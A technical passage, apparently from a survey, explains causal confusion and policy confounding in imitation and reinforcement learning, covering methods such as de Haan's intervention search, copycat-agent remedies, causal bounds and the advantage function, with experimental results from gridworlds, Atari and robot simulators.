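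Clones trained without the previous action as an input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those given it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than the other network, but scored lower when it played.

The previous action was an artificial addition, but a similar pattern had appeared in a driving study by Wang and colleagues, whose results de Haan and colleagues reproduce. The networks drove in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with or without a record of the car's recent path:

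| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with history predicted the expert better but drove about half as far. Its better score on held-out recordings rules out ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training data. But the comparison is weaker evidence than the tests with an added symbol, because nobody altered the history alone to see whether the network's driving changed. The collision counts also varied widely, with a spread of 5.72 around 6.49.

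### Finding the causes by intervention

One might hope to identify the nuisance variables by analysing the recordings more carefully. A standard test asks whether a variable still carries information about the action once Zᵗ is known. If it does, it must have its own arrow to the action. De Haan and colleagues applied this to MountainCar and measured the information in bits:

| Variable | Information about the action | Information once Zᵗ is known |
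|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (nuisance) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

In the last column, almost nothing appears to cause the expert's action, and the strongest candidate is the nuisance variable. The test fails because the car's motion is deterministic. The previous state and action fix the present state exactly, so the present state adds no information to them. The previous action is part of Zᵗ, so its true value in the last column is zero and the 0.027 is estimation error. Longer recordings would bring all three numbers closer to zero but would not separate causes from nuisance variables.

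De Haan and colleagues therefore use interventions, in three steps.

1. They train one network to imitate the expert from every possible selection of inputs. With n variables there are 2ⁿ selections, each written as a string G of n ones and zeros. For each training example, the program draws a random G, sets the variables marked 0 to zero, and gives the network both the remaining inputs and G itself. The result is a single network that contains 2ⁿ policies, one for each guess about what the expert was responding to.
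2. They compare these policies outside the recordings. In one version, the program picks a G, runs its policy for an episode and records the total reward. In the other, it runs a mixture of the policies, selects the situations in which they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. It then scores each policy by its agreement with the expert's answers.
3. They fit a linear regression of the score on G, which gives each variable a weight. The program uses the weights to choose which policies to try next, and finally keeps the variables whose presence raises the score.

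The regression makes the search feasible. For Pong, the input had 30 variables, which gives over a billion possible selections, but the regression has to estimate only 30 weights and a constant. It assumes that each variable adds a fixed amount to the score, which is only approximately true. For example, a ball's speed may be of little use to a policy that isn't also given the ball's position.

In MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies identified the correct variables within tens of episodes and brought the reward close to that of a clone that had never seen the previous action. Expert queries also identified the correct variables but raised the reward less. This approach still took far fewer queries than DAgger, a widely used method in which the expert labels the situations the learner gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of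 thousands in Hopper.

The Atari images first had to pass through an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and is trained to encourage each number to represent a separate aspect of the scene. The compression itself lowered performance somewhat. After accounting for that loss, running the policies eliminated the harm caused by the added symbol in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro. Expert queries did not work in the games.

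De Haan and colleagues also checked what the method had discarded in Pong. They replaced the numbers it had labelled as nuisance with random values and decoded the result back into images. The symbol changed, but the ball and paddles did not move.

The method works only if the inputs separate causes from nuisance variables. To show this, de Haan and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to MountainCar's three inputs, making each new input a blend of the original three. The rotation lost no information, but dropping one of the new inputs removed some information about each original input. After 30 episodes of running policies, the reward was -137 with separate inputs and -145 with rotated ones. After 20 expert queries, the rewards were -140 and -165. A camera image is closer to the rotated case, since no single pixel represents "the pedestrian", and the autoencoder has to undo the blending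 without information about which aspects matter.

Both versions also need something the recordings do not contain. One needs an expert who is still available. The other needs a total reward for each episode and permission to run policies that may be bad, which is a serious requirement for a real car.

### Copying the last action

Outside experiments, the screen does not show the expert's last action, but a network that sees several recent frames can often infer it. Designers have good reason to supply those frames, because a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. The policy may then learn to repeat the expert's last action, which Wen, Lin and colleagues call the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). In their example, a car waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. The recorded driver brakes at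 every step up to the change and accelerates at every step after it. A policy that repeats the previous action therefore predicts every step correctly except one, but on the road it would never drive off from the light.

They looked for this behaviour in clones that controlled six simulated robots and saw only the joint positions in the two latest frames. For each robot, a second network learned to predict the next action from the previous nine. The clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's for all six robots. In Hopper, the squared prediction error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. Clones that were more predictable relative to their experts also tended to earn less reward, and some HalfCheetah clones never started to move.

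Their remedy is to train the policy against an adversary. The policy's first layers turn the recent frames into a set of internal features, and its later layers choose an action from them. The adversary is trained to predict the previous action from the features, while the first layers are trained to make this difficult. The right next action is usually the same as the previous one, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the expert's current action. The adversary then doesn't need the features for anything the current action already reveals about the previous one, so training does not push the first layers to remove that information. A further penalty discourages features that carry more information than the policy needs.

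| Robot | Ordinary clone with history | Clone trained with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | -64 | -54 | -10 |
| Walker2D | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

In Hopper, the adversary without the extra penalty raised the reward from 293 to 683, although the clone's error in predicting the expert's actions was about ten times as high. Selecting the clone with the higher accuracy on recordings would therefore have given the lower reward.

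The method of de Haan and colleagues could handle four of the robots, and on those it did worse, with 100 episodes of interaction, than the adversarial method of Wen and colleagues, who believe it failed to separate the variables. The adversarial method does not need to separate them and works from recordings alone, but only because the designers specify which nuisance variable to suppress. It could not identify one, such as a brake light, by itself. Wen and colleagues also report that the improvement on tasks with image inputs was not yet significant.

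### Other ways to learn what the expert was responding to

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, look for nuisance variables without querying the expert or using a reward. Their method relies on the experimenters, who can usually choose the state in which a demonstration begins. If they choose it at random, nothing earlier can make the starting state correlate with the other variables.

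For each observed variable, their program looks for some part of the starting state, such as the angle of a pole, that correlates both with that variable at the first step and with the expert's actions over the next few steps. Such a part must exist if the variable reflects the state and the expert responds to the variable. If the program finds none, it hides the variable from the clone. The test has to use the first step because later on, almost everything is correlated through the same earlier events.

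Pfrommer and colleagues prove that with enough demonstrations, this procedure never hides a variable that the expert uses. It may still fail to hide some nuisance variables. The guarantee assumes that the expert reacts in the same way at every step and never responds to nuisance information.

They tested the method on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target. In CartPole, a square in the corner of the image changed colour with the expert's last action. In Reacher, the position of a red dot showed the last two torques. Clones trained with the method did much better than ordinary clones in both tasks and, in CartPole, came close to clones for which a person had covered the square. In Reacher a gap remained, which Pfrommer and colleagues attribute to imperfect separation of the variables, the same weakness seen in the rotated MountainCar.

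A human expert can also supply the missing information directly. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while playing 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes. They used this gaze data only during training, penalising the network whenever its internal activity was concentrated in parts of the image that the player had not been looking at.

When a symbol on the screen showed the previous action, the penalty raised scores by an average of 27.1% over ordinary cloning. In the unaltered games, it raised them by 13.0%. The larger gain with the symbol suggests that the penalty reduces reliance on it. But in 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained agent with the symbol still scored less than an ordinary clone without it. In Q*bert, the gaze-trained agent scored 5,840 and the clone scored 8,646. In a driving simulator, using gaze improved the driving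 score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new ones.

Gaze shows where the relevant feature is, so it helps when the misleading feature is elsewhere in the image. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method is not designed for the copycat problem, in which the misleading information lies in the change from one frame to the next. For example, a Pong player who watches the ball is looking at the right object, but the ball's recent movement may still reveal what the player just did.

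In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the teacher marks the features that matter. Someone teaching a robot arm to make coffee attaches physical markers to the cup and the coffee machine, and describes the steps in words. If a bowl always stands to the left of the cup during the demonstrations, the recorded movements fit both "go to the cup" and "go to the right of the bowl". In the experiments, robots trained without the markers sometimes learned to focus on the bowl and could not make coffee when it was gone. Like gaze, the markers are needed only during training, but the teacher must know which features matter and be able to point to them.

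### Changing the demonstrations instead of the inputs

Another approach removes demonstrations that create a misleading correlation and leaves the inputs unchanged. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested this on a real robot arm that had to take a book from a shelf. The robot had to pull the book vertically if another book lay on top of it, and horizontally otherwise. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but horizontal pulls were more common against a white background and vertical pulls against another colour.

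Agia and colleagues then tested the robot with the white background and with varying numbers and positions of other books. It succeeded in 44% of attempts. It often pulled horizontally even when a book was on top, and that book then fell.

To decide which demonstrations to remove, they ran the policy 25 times and recorded each attempt as a success (+1) or a failure (-1). They then used influence functions, which estimate how a trained network's output would change if one training example had counted slightly more, without retraining the network. The score of a demonstration is, in outline,

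average over attempts of (result of the attempt × influence of the demonstration on the actions taken in it)

A demonstration gets a low score if it made the actions in failed attempts more likely. Most of the lowest-scoring demonstrations were horizontal pulls in front of the white background. After the program removed half of the demonstrations, the combinations of background and movement were more balanced, and a newly trained policy succeeded in 84% of attempts.

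Two other selection methods did not fix the problem. One trained classifiers to recognize situations that occur in failed attempts, so it treated the stacked book as the cause, because the book was present whenever the robot failed in this way. The other favoured demonstrations with consistent movements, so it kept the horizontal pulls.

Each success rate comes from 25 attempts, so successes rose from 11 to 21. That increase is too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The test also kept the background white throughout, so it shows that the robot did better in the situation where it had been failing, but not whether the background still affected its movements. Testing for that effect would require changing the background while leaving the books in place.

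The remedy resembles adding levels with a randomly placed coin to CoinRun, since both weaken a correlation in the training data. Here, though, the designers needed only a record of success and failure under conditions that exposed the problem, and didn't have to know in advance that the problem was the background.

### When the log omits a cause

All these methods assume that the recording includes what the expert responded to, along with things the expert did not respond to. A different problem arises when the recording omits a cause of the expert's actions. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes the two problems and uses "causal confusion" only for the first. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, covers both with one model, in which the hazard on the road is a hidden confounder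 that makes the driver brake, which switches on the light.

The two cases need different remedies. Covering the brake light is enough if the camera shows the pedestrian, but otherwise it leaves the network without any information about when to brake.

Sometimes the remaining inputs are enough. In an experiment in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot learns from demonstrations to cross a windy maze. It cannot observe which way its body is facing, and instead has a compass that the wind disturbs. Methods that use the compass produce policies that steer the robot into walls when the wind changes direction. Methods that account for the causal structure ignore the compass and learn to navigate by position, joint angles and velocities.

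In the machine operator example, no such substitute exists if the log never recorded the condition U of the raw material. The only remaining evidence is that action 1 succeeded in 325 of 500 runs and action 0 in 175 of 500, which makes the worse action look better.

We can still work out what the log implies without any assumption about U. To know how often action 1 would succeed if someone always chose it, we would need its result in all 1,000 runs. In 500 of them we have it, with 325 successes. In the other 500, the operator took action 0, and the log contains nothing about how action 1 would have gone. It might have failed every time or succeeded every time, so the total lies between 325 and 825. In general,

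P(Y = 1, A = a) ≤ P(Y = 1 | do(A = a)) ≤ P(Y = 1, A = a) + P(A ≠ a)

| | Lower bound | Upper bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.325 | 0.825 | 0.45 |
| Action 0 | 0.175 | 0.675 | 0.55 |

The bounds overlap, so we cannot tell from the log which action is better. Action 1 could be better by as much as 0.65 or worse by as much as 0.35. A longer log would not help, because the width of each interval is the share of runs in which the operator chose the other action.

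Bounds of this kind can never show that one action is better than another. To rule out action 0, its upper bound would have to be below action 1's lower bound. The upper bound for action 0 is 1 minus the share of all runs in which action 0 was taken and failed. The lower bound for action 1 is the share of all runs in which action 1 was taken and succeeded. No run counts towards both shares, so they add up to at most 1, and action 0's upper bound is never below action 1's lower bound.

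### Assumptions that would settle the question

The easiest assumption, that no hidden confounder exists, turns the bounds into exact values, 0.65 and 0.35, but here it leads to the wrong action. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that this assumption is common in the literature on learning from logs but cannot be tested in practice unless someone randomized the actions. They recommend deriving it from a causal graph, where a subject expert can examine each arrow.

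A graph may show that adjusting for a recorded variable is enough, even though another variable is missing. Suppose the operator never saw the material and chose the action using only a gauge reading, which the log includes. Among runs with the same reading, the quality of the material has no further influence on the choice of action, so adjusting for the reading gives the correct answer even if the gauge is inaccurate.

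Another possibility is to record how the action produces its effect. Suppose that the action affects success only by making the machine run hot or cool, that the material does not affect the temperature, and that the log contains these figures:

| | Action 1 | Action 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that were hot | 60% | 10% |
| Success rate in hot runs | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Success rate in cool runs | 0.77 | 0.37 |

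These agree with the overall rates of 0.65 and 0.35. Among runs with the same action, hot and cool runs used the same mix of material, so the difference between them is the effect of temperature. Heat lowers the success rate by 0.2 in both columns. Action 1 makes hot runs more common by 50 percentage points, so it lowers the success rate by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This is the correct answer, obtained without any record of the material. The general rule, which Pearl named the front-door adjustment, is

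P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σ_w P(w | a) Σ_a′ P(Y | w, a′) P(a′)

where w is the recorded intermediate variable, here the temperature. For actions 1 and 0 it gives 0.45 and 0.55.

The result depends on the assumptions about temperature. If poor material also made the machine run hot, the difference between hot and cool runs would partly reflect the material, and the calculation would be wrong. Bareinboim and colleagues describe the do-calculus, three rules that can derive such a formula from a given graph whenever one exists. If the rules yield none, no method can obtain the effect from the log and that graph alone.

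Noisy measurements of the hidden variable can also help. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* treats them as proxies and derives equations that recover the expert's policy from recordings alone when the proxies meet certain conditions.

### Combining a log with active trials

Setting the action at random in an experiment avoids these assumptions, but it takes many runs. The experimenter would need about 390 runs of each action to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 0.45 and 0.55 at the usual 5% significance level.

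Treating logged runs as if they were trials, to shorten the experiment, can be worse than discarding them. Suppose an agent starts with the log's averages, 0.65 for action 1 and 0.35 for action 0, each based on 500 runs, and always takes the action with the higher average. It starts with action 1, which succeeds 45% of the time, so that action's average falls towards 0.45. Because the average never reaches 0.35, the agent never tries action 0.

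The safer approach, which Bareinboim and colleagues call causal offline-to-online learning, takes only bounds from the log. *Efficient Transfer Learning via Causal Bounds* (2023) describes a version for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions. It has two parts:

- Before the trials begin, the algorithm discards every action whose upper bound is below the lower bound of some other action, after allowing for sampling error in the log.
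- During the trials, it works with optimistic estimates of each action's success rate, which are high for actions it has rarely tried. It calculates one estimate from the trials alone and another that also takes account of the upper bound from the log.

The first part cannot use the operator's bounds, because bounds derived without assumptions never exclude an action. It needs narrower bounds, which require further knowledge about the hidden variable. The second part can use any upper bound below 1. For example, if the agent tries action 0 three times and succeeds each time, the log still implies that the action's long-run success rate is at most 0.675.

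How many trials this saves depends on where the bounds lie. An upper bound of 0.825 on action 1 is well above the 0.55 that action 0 achieves, so the agent would still have to try action 1 many times to find out that it is worse. If further knowledge lowered that bound to 0.5, the agent would need at most a few trials of action 1. *Robustly Improving Bandit Algorithms with Confounded and Selection Biased Offline Data* (2023) extends the approach to logs that are also missing some runs non-randomly. It guarantees that an agent that uses the bounds does no worse than one that ignores the log, even when the bounds are loose.

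## Correlations created by the agent's own policy

An agent that learns by acting can create a misleading correlation itself, unlike in CoinRun, where the designers placed the coin beside the wall, or in the driving recordings, where the driver's braking turned on the light. Once the agent settles on a regular route, it can infer from its location facts it would otherwise have to remember, so it can stop attending to them without losing reward.

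Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. They give the example of an office robot that learns to fetch coffee and make copies. The shortest way to the coffee machine is along a corridor, so the robot normally enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. If something blocks the corridor, the robot goes through the printer room to get coffee but returns with a copy instead, because it has learned to treat being in that room as a sign that someone wants copies.

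The robot lacks out-of-trajectory generalization, the ability to behave correctly on unusual routes through the same environment. The route through the printer room was always available to it, unlike a wet floor or a request for a glass of water, which would have been new.

### The Frozen T-Maze

Suau and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small gridworld. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, and it must then travel to the goal of that colour at the far end of the maze. Reaching the correct goal gives a reward of +1 and reaching the wrong one gives -1. Each step gives -0.1, so detours reduce the total reward. The agent sees its location at every step, and its network receives a stack of recent observations, which allows it to remember the signal.

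Early in training the agent needs this memory, because it might reach any cell after either signal. The maze has an upper and a lower route that do not overlap, so once the agent always takes the upper route after green and the lower route after purple, its location reveals which signal it saw. From then on, a rule that uses only location earns as much reward as one that also uses the signal.

Suau and colleagues trained the agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used learning algorithm, and tested them in a version of the maze where a patch of ice in the middle pushes an agent from the upper route to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that remembered a green signal could still reach the green goal, but the trained agents could no longer choose the correct goal after being pushed onto the other route. Their average return on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell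 as they committed to their usual routes.

Ice was also new to the agents, so a low score there does not by itself prove that they had stopped using the signal. Suau and colleagues therefore switched the signal from green to purple in the agent's stack of observations, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. The agent had learned to use its memory of the signal and then stopped using it. Before training, the switch had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect in the upper right cell. By 30,000 steps that effect had weakened, and by 100,000 it had disappeared, while the effect at the starting cell had kept growing.

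### Descriptions that work only on the usual route

A state abstraction, written Φ(s), is a reduced description of the situation that keeps some variables and drops the rest. In the T-Maze, the full state s is the history of everything the agent has seen and done. Suau and colleagues call an abstraction a Markov state representation if the variables it drops are not needed to predict the reward or the abstraction's own next value. For every state s and action a,

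R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) and P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

The initial signal and the current location together meet this condition, but location alone does not, because reaching the green goal earns +1 after a green signal and -1 after a purple one.

An abstraction is π-Markov if the same equations hold for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there. If π always uses the two separate routes, location alone is π-Markov from the first step onwards. A policy that never moves needs no variables, since it always gets the same reward.

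To test for confounding, we compare a prediction conditional on the abstraction with a prediction when someone sets the abstraction's value from outside. Policy π confounds an abstraction if, for some state and action,

R_π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R_π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same kind of difference appears in the probabilities of the next Φ. When the agent follows its usual policy and is at the green goal, the reward is +1. Setting the location to the green goal means considering every history that could go with that location, including those with a purple signal, so the reward could be +1 or -1.

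In the causal graph, the signal affects which goal gives a reward, and it also affects the agent's location through the agent's first action. The policy creates the arrow from the signal to that action, just as the machine operator's habits linked the raw material to the choice of action. If the agent chose its moves at random, this arrow would be missing and the agent's location would carry no information about the signal.

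Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a π-Markov abstraction needs only some of the variables in a minimal Markov one, the policy has confounded it. Without confounding, the abstraction's predictions would hold in every state, which would make it Markov too. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about memory. If two settings look the same at some point but require incompatible actions there, an agent that is near-optimal in both must have different memory contents at that point. In the icy maze, an agent that slips onto the lower route after a green signal sees the same location as one that belongs there after a purple signal, so it must remember the signal to do well in both cases.

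These results show which shortcuts would work under a given policy, but an agent might not use an available shortcut. To establish that it does, we need a test of reliance, such as switching the signal.

### Keys, rows and clocks

The same thing can happen with the agent's own progress. In Key2Door, an agent has to collect a key near the left end of a corridor and then open a door at the right end. During training it starts near the key, so it always has the key by the time it approaches the door. When Suau and colleagues started agents trained with PPO close to the door without the key, the agents did badly.

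In the third gridworld, Diversion, the agent can always see both its column and its row, so it doesn't need memory. Because the best route stays in the top row, the agent can ignore which row it is in. When a diversion sign forced PPO agents into the bottom row, their performance dropped there too.

Policy confounding can also make an irrelevant feature useful. If an agent always starts in the same place and makes the same moves, it can infer its location from the time and choose every action by looking at a clock. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, had found something similar in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the agent was rewarded for moving right. An agent that saw only the scoreboard and timer could still reach the target score on the training levels. Blacking out the scoreboard and timer during training raised the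 average reward on unseen levels by only about a tenth, from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

### Why on-policy training is more exposed

An on-policy algorithm such as PPO learns only from rollouts of the current policy, so once the agent settles on a route, the data soon contain little else. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from rollouts of earlier versions of the policy, stored in a replay buffer. Those versions explored more, so the buffer still contains cases in which the usual correlation fails.

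The problem can arise with neural networks because they can learn to treat different states alike. A lookup table has a separate entry for each state, so it would not merge "lower route after green" with "lower route after purple", no matter how rarely one of them occurred.

In all three gridworlds, agents trained with the off-policy algorithm DQN (deep Q-network) still performed optimally in both the ordinary and the altered versions long after their policies had settled. PPO and DQN differ in many other ways, so changing only the size of DQN's replay buffer gives better evidence. DQN performed well on the ice when the buffer held 100,000 steps of experience, but when it held only the latest 10,000, performance there declined after the initial exploration because the buffer had filled with near-identical rollouts.

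Suau and colleagues also tried adding randomness. DQN with the small buffer coped with the ice if it kept taking random actions 10% of the time. PPO coped if the environment replaced its chosen action with a random one 20% of the time. The same remedies worked in Diversion but not in Key2Door. Random actions can also be dangerous outside a simulator, and enough of them will change which policy is best.

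Off-policy training does not give complete protection either. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 160 agents to control four simulated robots, then started each agent from the middle of other agents' successful rollouts. With the Humanoid robot, PPO agents failed from 81.6% of the states they took over from other PPO agents, compared with a failure rate of 3.9% in ordinary tests. For SAC (soft actor-critic), an off-policy algorithm that encourages varied actions, the rates were 38.0% and 0.92%. Each agent tended to balance by holding its upper body in its own posture, and it had to get back to that posture after taking over. With the four-legged Ant robot, which is harder to topple, average failure rates were 10% or less.

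Suau and colleagues regard these failures as a simple form of policy confounding. That may be right, but a handover changes the robot's whole posture at once, so the test does not identify a feature the agents wrongly relied on. The agents may never have learned to recover from such positions. More varied starting points helped in either case. When Lan and colleagues started some of SAC's training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier in training, its failure rates fell by more than a factor of three in most settings.

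*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) introduces Explore-Go, a method for varying the starting points that also works with on-policy algorithms. Each training episode begins with a random number of steps by a policy that explores without regard to reward. The agent then takes over from the state reached and trains only on what follows.

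A cross-shaped gridworld in which the agent must reach the centre illustrates the problem. Each of its four training versions has a different background colour and starting position. On the shortest routes, the colour perfectly predicts the correct move, but this correlation disappears once the agent trains from every position against every colour. An ordinary PPO agent learned all four versions but failed on a white background, while an agent trained with Explore-Go generalized to it.

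Exploring more can make an agent do worse on new layouts. In a larger gridworld with four rooms, DQN agents that kept exploring throughout each episode visited more of the environment than Explore-Go agents, but they estimated the value of states less accurately and did worse on new layouts. An agent that only passes through a state while exploring does not learn how well its own policy would do from there, and training on bad estimates can introduce new spurious correlations. Explore-Go avoids this by letting the agent finish the task from the unusual state it reached by exploring.

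### How the advantage function weakens the effect

A standard component of many on-policy algorithms can also reduce policy confounding, as Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, shows. These algorithms, known as policy gradient methods, run the current policy and then adjust the network to make each sampled action more or less likely. In the simplest version, the size of the adjustment depends on the action's value Q(s, a), which is the expected return after taking action a in state s. Most implementations use the advantage instead:

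A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

Here V(Φ(s)) is the average value over all states and actions that share the description Φ(s), weighted by how often they occur under the current policy. Subtracting it makes the adjustments less noisy, which is the usual reason for doing so.

Suau proves that the advantage can also be written as

A(s, a) = (1 − p) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

where p is the probability of this state-action pair among all pairs with the same description, and Q̃ is the average value of the others. The proof is short. V(Φ(s)) equals pQ(s, a) + (1 − p)Q̃, and subtracting this from Q(s, a) gives the result. The more common a pair is, the more the factor 1 − p reduces its weight.

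Suau's version of Key2Door shows the agent whether it has the key. Opening the door earns 1 with the key and 0 without it, and each step costs 0.01. Suppose the network ignores the key, so that moving right beside the door looks the same with the key as without it. Ignoring occasional moves to the left, suppose these two cases have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The average value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and the weights change as follows:

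| Moving right beside the door | Probability | Weight using the value | Weight using the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the key | 0.9 | 1 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| Without the key | 0.1 | 0 | 0 − 0.9 = -0.9 |

With values as weights, 90 out of 100 samples make moving right more likely. The other ten, in which moving right failed, have a weight of zero, so the agent learns nothing from them. With advantages as weights, the 90 successes contribute 90 × 0.1 = 9 and the ten failures contribute 10 × (-0.9) = -9. These cancel in any part of the network that treats the two cases alike. This leaves an incentive to move right more often with the key and less often without it.

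Suau also calculated the advantages in the full problem, including moves to the left, for policies that take the best action with different probabilities:

| Probability of the best action | Probability of having the key beside the door | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | -0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | -0.960 |
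| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | -0.994 |

Even an agent that moves at random has the key on 83% of its visits to the cell beside the door. The last row may also explain why random actions did not help in the earlier Key2Door experiment. With two possible actions, an agent that has 20% of its moves replaced with random ones still takes the best action 90% of the time, so it almost never arrives without the key.

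The theorem assumes that Q comes at least partly from the returns in actual rollouts, which depend on whether the agent had the key. If a network that ignores the key also estimates Q, the formula does not hold in this form.

### Why sampling matters

Subtracting V makes no difference to the exact gradient, the adjustment an algorithm would make if it could average over every possible rollout. V does not depend on the action, and the probabilities of the actions in any state must add up to 1, so

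Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. Anything that multiplies this sum, including V, contributes nothing. With values as weights, moving right without the key still has a weight of zero, but the exact gradient also includes every case of moving left without the key. Those cases have positive values, so they make moving left more likely and moving right less likely.

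A real algorithm works from a small batch of samples, which may contain no visits to the door without the key. Weighting by values means the batch keeps pushing the network at full strength towards moving right, which can also make the agent more likely to move right without the key, whereas weighting by advantages makes the push close to zero. The advantage cannot supply the missing samples, but it makes the common case less likely to overwrite what the agent learned from earlier visits without the key.

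Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, had already shown that subtracting a different number from the rewards can change what an agent learns even when the exact gradient stays the same. In one experiment, an agent chose between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, and the algorithm added 1 to both, so each update made the sampled action more likely, even when it was the worse one. Depending on the size of the updates, 5%, 14% or 22% of runs settled on the worse action. With on-policy sampling, a bad update makes the agent choose the worse action more often, which leads to more bad updates. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting the value function can ensure that this type of algorithm converges to the best policy.

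### Experiments with the advantage function

Suau trained agents in Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, three tiny environments that Suau and colleagues had designed to produce policy confounding. The training used PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method. Agents trained with advantages did well in both the ordinary and the altered environments, while those trained with values did poorly in the altered ones. The Key2Door corridor has only seven locations, and each training run took less than five minutes on a laptop. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

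Switching the signal in the T-Maze confirmed that the two kinds of agent used different features. After 100,000 steps, the agent trained with values largely ignored the signal except at the start, while the one trained with advantages used it throughout the maze. The agent trained with values had also settled on one route for each signal. The other agent kept using several equally good routes, so its location never became a reliable substitute for the signal. This probably accounts for part of the benefit of training with advantages.

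Larger batches are more likely to include the rare cases, so they should help agents trained with values. They helped in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze.

The PPO agents in *Bad Habits* had failed even though PPO normally uses advantages. Suau suspected the cause was normalization, a step in most versions of PPO that rescales the advantages in each batch, typically to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When Suau trained agents with and without this step, the agents with it did poorly in the altered environments.

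In the example with the key, normalization would leave the ratio between the two weights unchanged, contrary to Suau's explanation that it removes the scaling by probability. The mean there is already 0 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so 0.1 and -0.9 become 0.33 and -3. Normalization does remove the tendency of updates to shrink as one case dominates. If every visit in a batch is with the key, the advantages are all close to zero, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences.

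## Choosing what the agent sees by causal role

A policy cannot rely on what it cannot observe, so designers can prevent some spurious dependence by removing inputs before training, as covering the dashboard did for the cloned driver. However, it is difficult to know which inputs to remove.

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues showed how much this can matter in CartPole, where the agent normally receives four physical measurements of the cart and pole. They added eight inputs that indicated the best action during training but were pure noise in the test. They trained one agent on all twelve inputs and another, called CausalPPO, on only the original four.

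| Version of the task | Twelve inputs: training → test | Four inputs: training → test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pole | 416 → 15 | 500 → 500 |
| Long pole | 460 → 23 | 487 → 487 |
| Heavy pole | 490 → 14 | 346 → 347 |

The experimenters removed the eight spurious inputs by hand, so the experiment shows the benefit of knowing which inputs are spurious but not how to identify them. The four-input agent's training and test scores could also differ only by chance, because only the eight inputs it didn't see changed between training and test.

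To choose inputs for imitation learning, de Haan and colleagues searched over subsets of the inputs and compared how well the resulting policies performed. The methods below instead choose inputs by each variable's causal role in the environment.

### Invariance across environments

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, use differences between training environments. The process that produces the reward should stay the same from one environment to the next, while a spurious relation may change. Their procedure takes a set of rollouts, each labelled with its environment, and a list of observed variables:

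1. Take the reward as the target. For every subset of the variables, fit a prediction of the target and check whether the same prediction holds in all environments. Select the variables that belong to every subset that passes.
2. Take each selected variable as a new target, and look for its causes at the previous time step in the same way.
3. Stop when no new variables turn up, and give the policy everything selected so far.

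The first step is invariant causal prediction, a statistical method from 2016. The second step is needed because an agent has to predict its return, not just its next reward. In CartPole, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the next reward, but the agent also needs the two velocities to predict later rewards, because they determine how the position and angle change.

The output is the set of the reward's causal ancestors, the variables with a chain of arrows leading to the reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that this set is a Markov state representation in every environment of the family. They assume that the observation determines the underlying state, that variables affect one another only from one step to the next, and that the environments differ in ways that do not affect the reward.

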